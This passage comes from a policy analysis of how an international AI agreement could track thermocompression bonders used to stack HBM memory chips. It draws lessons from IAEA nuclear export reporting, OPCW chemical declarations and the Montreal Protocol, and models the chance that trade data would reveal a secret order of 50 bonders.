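The failures are better documented. From 1990, investigators in Iraq found that its secret nuclear programme had depended on imported equipment, including items that also had ordinary industrial uses. That discovery led to the new reporting rules, but the rules did not expose Libya's programme. Tarvainen, then head of the IAEA's trade analysis unit, recalls in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that the agency had detected weak signs of undeclared activity in Libya but did not understand whether they mattered. The programme became public in December 2003. A Swiss family's help with Libya's uranium centrifuges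 had been "all but invisible to authorities for many years", according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related*.

The agency set up Tarvainen's unit in November 2004. In 2006 it began asking governments and companies to share information about refused exports and purchase enquiries that never became sales. A secret programme that has to buy on the open market leaves traces even when a supplier turns it down. For bonders, a refused enquiry might be more informative than a customs total, since it shows which model the buyer wanted.

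The nuclear system also shows how quickly a list of equipment can become outdated. The protocol's export list comes from the one supplier countries used in 1994. Those countries have since revised their list more than a dozen times, but as of 2023 the protocol's list had never changed. Mayhew (2022) reports in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that a committee set up in 2005 considered an update, among other proposals, but could not agree on any recommendations. An AI treaty that listed only TC bonders could also become outdated once memory makers adopt hybrid bonding.

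Mayhew also reports that when countries negotiated the protocol, an IAEA official distinguished items that are necessary and sufficient signs of a process that produces nuclear material from items that are only suggestive. Every packaging machine would be only suggestive, even a TC bonder, since factories also use TC bonders for processors.

### Mismatches in chemical and ozone reporting

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, importing and exporting countries both report the same trade in annual declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and close ingredients with few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses more widely.

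The latest discrepancy rate is about 70%. In its report on 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member countries in 2023 that were above the reporting threshold. Of these, 567 showed discrepancies, involving 89 countries. Most of the discrepancies presumably have innocent causes, such as different dates, customs codes or ways of measuring a mixture. If hundreds of shipments were being smuggled each year, the system would look very different from the one OPCW describes.

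Schedule 1 declarations matched far better. Both the sending and receiving countries reported 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, and only the receiving country reported the other.

The difference matters because a mismatch is weak evidence of diversion when honest errors are common. If one transfer in a hundred involves a diversion, every diversion produces a mismatch, and 70% of honest transfers also mismatch, then only 1.4% of mismatches would be diversions. If one honest transfer in 29 mismatches, the share rises to about 23%. TC bonders are expensive and few, so reports about them could probably be as accurate as those for Schedule 1. Reports about blades, spare parts and ordinary packaging tools would more likely resemble those for the other two schedules.

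Inspections also found errors in what countries declared about their own factories. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024 and recommended in 108 cases that the country add information to its declaration. Three inspection teams went to plants that did not qualify for inspection, because the declarations were wrong. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainty" in any of the 200 inspections, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. An AI treaty body should expect many mistakes in declarations from countries that are complying.

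The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires countries to report their yearly production, imports and exports of each chemical. Its best-known failure involved the production of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, even though countries had agreed to stop making it. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

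Trade reports were unlikely to reveal a gas that factories made and used in the same country, but air samples did. Trade reports would also miss Chinese-made bonders used in China, but a packaging line emits nothing that a distant monitoring station could recognise.

### Would fifty bonders show up?

Suppose a Chinese buyer secretly orders 50 TC bonders from South Korea to stack HBM outside an agreement. *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* (Hong, 2026) puts the price at roughly 3 billion won per machine, so the order would cost about $100 million. That is 0.2% of the $47 billion of chip equipment that China imported in 2024, according to TrendForce.

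Ordinary changes in the total are much larger. *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025), an analysis of Chinese customs data, put imports at $7.1 billion in September 2025, up 68% from August. That implies a rise of about $2.9 billion, nearly 30 times the value of the bonders. September may have been unusual, but much smaller changes would also hide the order. TrendForce's figures imply that imports from Japan alone rose by about $260 million between the first and second quarters of 2025.

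Hanmi's total sales would not reveal the order either. They were 50.9 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hong, and a broker expected 227.6 billion in the second. The expected increase of 177 billion won is more than the price of all 50 bonders. Customers had delayed orders while they switched to HBM4, which explained the expected increase.

A narrower customs line would work better, and the best candidate is South Korea's line for die attach machines and wire bonders, restricted to exports to China. Nikkei Asia put South Korea's exports of all chip equipment to China at $1.4 billion in 2024, or about $117 million a month. If all 50 bonders left in one month, they would nearly double that monthly total, and the percentage jump in the narrower line would be even larger.

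A careful buyer would spread out the deliveries to hide them. How well this works depends on how much the line's monthly exports normally vary. The table uses a standard deviation of $20 million a month, which is illustrative rather than measured. The analyst raises an alarm when a month's exports are more than $40 million, or two standard deviations, above average.

| Delivery of the 50 bonders | Extra exports per month | Chance of at least one alarm | Chance of an alarm without the secret order |
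|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $100m | over 99% | 2% |
| Six months | $17m | 54% | 13% |
| One year | $8m | 50% | 24% |
| Two years | $4m | 59% | 42% |

In the last row, an alarm is fairly likely over two years, but it would be nearly as likely if nobody had ordered anything, so an alarm would be weak evidence of an order. The calculation also assumes that each month's variation is random and independent. A large factory project could raise exports for several months in a row and cause more false alarms than calculated.

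Adding up the monthly figures over a year would not reliably reveal the secret order. Random variation in the yearly total would have a standard deviation of about $69 million ($20 million times the square root of 12). The order would put the total only about 1.4 standard deviations above average, still too little to raise an alarm.

A treaty body would have to watch more than one line. If it followed two lines for each of eight exporting countries, it would check 192 monthly figures a year and get about four false alarms if every country complied. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut false alarms to about one every four years, but a buyer could then receive up to about 30 bonders in an average month without triggering an alarm.

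Smaller orders would be even easier to miss. By the earlier estimate, CXMT needed at most nine bonders at the end of 2025. They would cost less than $20 million, which is within one month's ordinary variation in this example.

Prices can help identify controlled goods when trade totals can't. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, examines pressure sensors, whose customs code covers both export-controlled and ordinary models. The controlled sensors cost around $1,000, so the researchers filtered two years of monthly exports to one country, keeping only those with an average price between $800 and $1,200. This left a much shorter list of shipments worth asking about.

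The same filter could pick out bonders priced at around $2 million each. It would work best on individual customs declarations, which some countries release to commercial data services, because a monthly average can hide a few TC bonders among many cheap wire bonders. It would also flag expensive bonders used for ordinary processors. A seller willing to help the buyer could evade it by declaring a low price for the machine and charging the rest as installation or training.

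### What a treaty could add

Separate customs codes for TC bonders and hybrid bonders would remove most of the wire bonders and die attach machines from the count. Countries could create these codes quickly by adding their own digits to the shared six-digit code. But Versino and colleagues point out that many countries withhold statistics that would reveal a single company's shipments. Korean export figures for TC bonders would mostly reflect Hanmi's sales, so South Korea might have to send them to the treaty body confidentially instead of publishing them.

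A new code would still depend on exporters labelling equipment honestly. An exporter could declare a TC bonder as a wire bonder, and customs officers would have little reason to check because no duty is at stake. But a mislabelled bonder might stand out because of its price or weight.

Supplier reports would be a much stronger check than trade records because they would track individual machines. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) provide a model that would need few changes.

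| Information | What the IAEA asks for | Equivalent for a TC bonder |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Maker, main specifications and serial numbers | Maker, model, serial number and the thinnest chip it can handle |
| Quantity | Number of items | Number of machines |
| Place of use | Name and address of the organisation that will use the item | Company, plant and building |
| Date | Actual or expected date of export | Dates of export and installation |
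| Deadline | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter | Same |
| No exports | A report marked "Nothing to declare" | Same |

The building matters because a company can run a declared plant next to an undeclared one. Requiring suppliers to report even when they have nothing to declare also stops them from hiding a sale by staying silent and later calling it an oversight.

A buyer could get around supplier reports by naming a harmless plant as the destination and moving the machine after installation. This would be harder if suppliers also had to report the serial number and location of each bonder their engineers repaired. Those reports would eventually reveal that a machine had moved, unless its owner did without the supplier's help. A buyer could also buy from a supplier in a country outside the treaty, so the scheme would need to cover at least South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands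 and the United States.

Importing countries could confirm the arrival of each machine by serial number. The IAEA requests confirmation only for selected exports, but there are few enough TC bonders that a treaty could require it for every one. Comparing the exporter's and importer's reports would reveal clerical errors, lost shipments and buyers who deceive their own government, but not cheating by the importing government itself, which could confirm that a machine had arrived at the declared plant and then move it.

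Owners would also have to report when they resell or scrap a machine. Otherwise, the treaty body's list would gradually fill with machines that no longer exist or have changed hands. An owner could falsely report a bonder as scrapped, or scrap only the frame and keep the bonding head, the part that places the chips. Inspectors could reduce that risk by watching the head being destroyed or checking its serial number.

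Inspecting a sample would show whether the reports are true. If a country declared 200 bonders and had secretly moved ten, inspectors who checked 40 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If it had moved only three, the chance would be 49%. The OPCW inspects a larger share of the sites it considers riskiest. In 2024 it visited 39% of Schedule 1 facilities but only 3% of Schedule 3 sites. An AI treaty body could similarly visit memory packagers more often than packagers of car chips.

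The owner could try to defeat an inspection by borrowing a similar bonder for the day or changing a serial plate, though short notice would make both harder. More fundamentally, inspectors working from a list of declared machines can tell only whether those machines are present. To find an undeclared line, they need a reason to visit a building that isn't on the list and the right to enter it.

### Machines that the reports would miss

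Almost all of these measures would miss Chinese-made bonders, because those machines cross no border and no foreign supplier sells them. For chips, Wasil and colleagues also list local manufacture as a way to evade customs analysis, along with the use of older chips.

The nuclear protocol partly addresses this by requiring countries to declare, as well as their exports, where companies carry out 15 kinds of manufacturing, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges, and on what scale. An AI treaty could require the same for every factory that makes bonders, whether or not it exports them. Chinese toolmakers would then report serial numbers on the same terms as Hanmi. But a government that wanted a secret packaging line could still order the machines from an undeclared workshop.

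Imported parts would make such a workshop easier to run. A Chinese company could buy precise motors, heaters, cameras and controllers separately and assemble a bonder itself. These parts have many ordinary uses and fall under broad trade codes, so requiring reports on all of them would produce a large amount of data with a high rate of mismatches, as with the less sensitive chemicals. Tracking only complete bonding heads would be more practical, though a capable toolmaker could learn to build those too.

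Machines that China bought before the treaty are a more immediate problem. Most of the bonders needed no licence, so there may be no government list of where they are. The treaty would have to start with an inventory. If a country left ten machines out, all its later reports of sales, resales and scrapping could agree with the inventory while those ten were still in use.

Suppliers' old sales records could be used to check the inventory. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained several years of Chinese customer data from five toolmakers, so companies can produce such records, at least for recent years. Hanmi's and ASMPT's delivery and service files would probably identify most foreign TC bonders in China, but they would be less reliable for machines that had since changed owners.

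A buyer could also avoid the listed machine by using a standard flip-chip bonder for some processors, switching to hybrid bonding, or sending chips to a packager in a country outside the treaty. To cover each route, the treaty body would have to add machines to its list or countries to its membership.

The scheme could still be worthwhile if it made cheating difficult and slow. Ansari argues that AI verification should aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspection does, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. To hide 50 foreign bonders, a government would have to falsify import confirmations, keep service engineers away, and deceive or exclude inspectors. Hiding 50 domestic ones would be easier, so access to sites would become more important than trade data as Chinese tools improve.

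### Why China or suppliers would share the data

China has a good reason to refuse a reporting scheme, because a list of its bonders by serial number and building would show the United States which plants to restrict next. Chinese companies have already used unlisted affiliates to keep buying equipment, and an honest declaration would expose those arrangements. China would probably see the scheme as help for its rival as long as the United States uses information about Chinese plants to tighten its controls.

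China might agree if reporting replaced some of the controls. Nuclear trade has long worked similarly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons can import specialised equipment only if they accept inspections. An AI treaty could let declared plants buy bonders, parts and service while denying them to undeclared ones. That offer would be worth most to China while foreign bonders are clearly better than domestic ones, so it will lose value over time.

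China would also want the same information from other countries, so the agreement would have to cover SK hynix's plants in South Korea and Micron's in Taiwan and the United States, as well as CXMT's in Hefei. China has accepted some reporting of sensitive trade before. Goodman and Stern note that in 1991 it promised to report its exports of nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons. China also hosts OPCW inspections of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there, though it benefits from having them destroyed.

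Part of the scheme could begin without China's consent. South Korea, Japan and the other exporting countries could require their own suppliers to report every bonder they ship to China, as nuclear exporters report sales to countries outside the protocol. China would need to cooperate to confirm arrivals, report resales, declare domestic production and admit inspectors. A scheme imposed from outside might also encourage Chinese buyers to choose domestic machines, which would make the reports less complete each year.

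Suppliers have commercial reasons to object. The number of bonders at a plant indicates how much HBM it can make, and SK hynix would not want Samsung or Micron to learn that from a leaked report. The IAEA protects company and government information under confidentiality rules, and Tarvainen reports that several countries have been willing to share information about refused exports on those terms. A treaty body for AI would need similar rules, and probably a ban on passing the data to the agencies that write export controls.

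Reporting would be a small burden. Hanmi already discloses its largest contracts, and Hong's article about the June 2026 order gives the buyer, model, value and delivery deadline, so a report would mainly need to add the serial numbers and building. Most suppliers would presumably rather report their sales to China than lose them under a law like the MATCH Act.

Voluntary reporting would be easier to start but is unlikely to be enough. When the IAEA's staff proposed universal reporting of nuclear exports in 1992, so many governments resisted that the board settled for a voluntary scheme the following year. By 2022, 35 countries and the European Union had committed to it, but few had submitted reports, partly because the Additional Protocol had made much of the same reporting compulsory. For bonders, a voluntary scheme would work only if Hanmi and a few competitors all kept taking part, and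 any company that stayed out could win the customers who most wanted secrecy.
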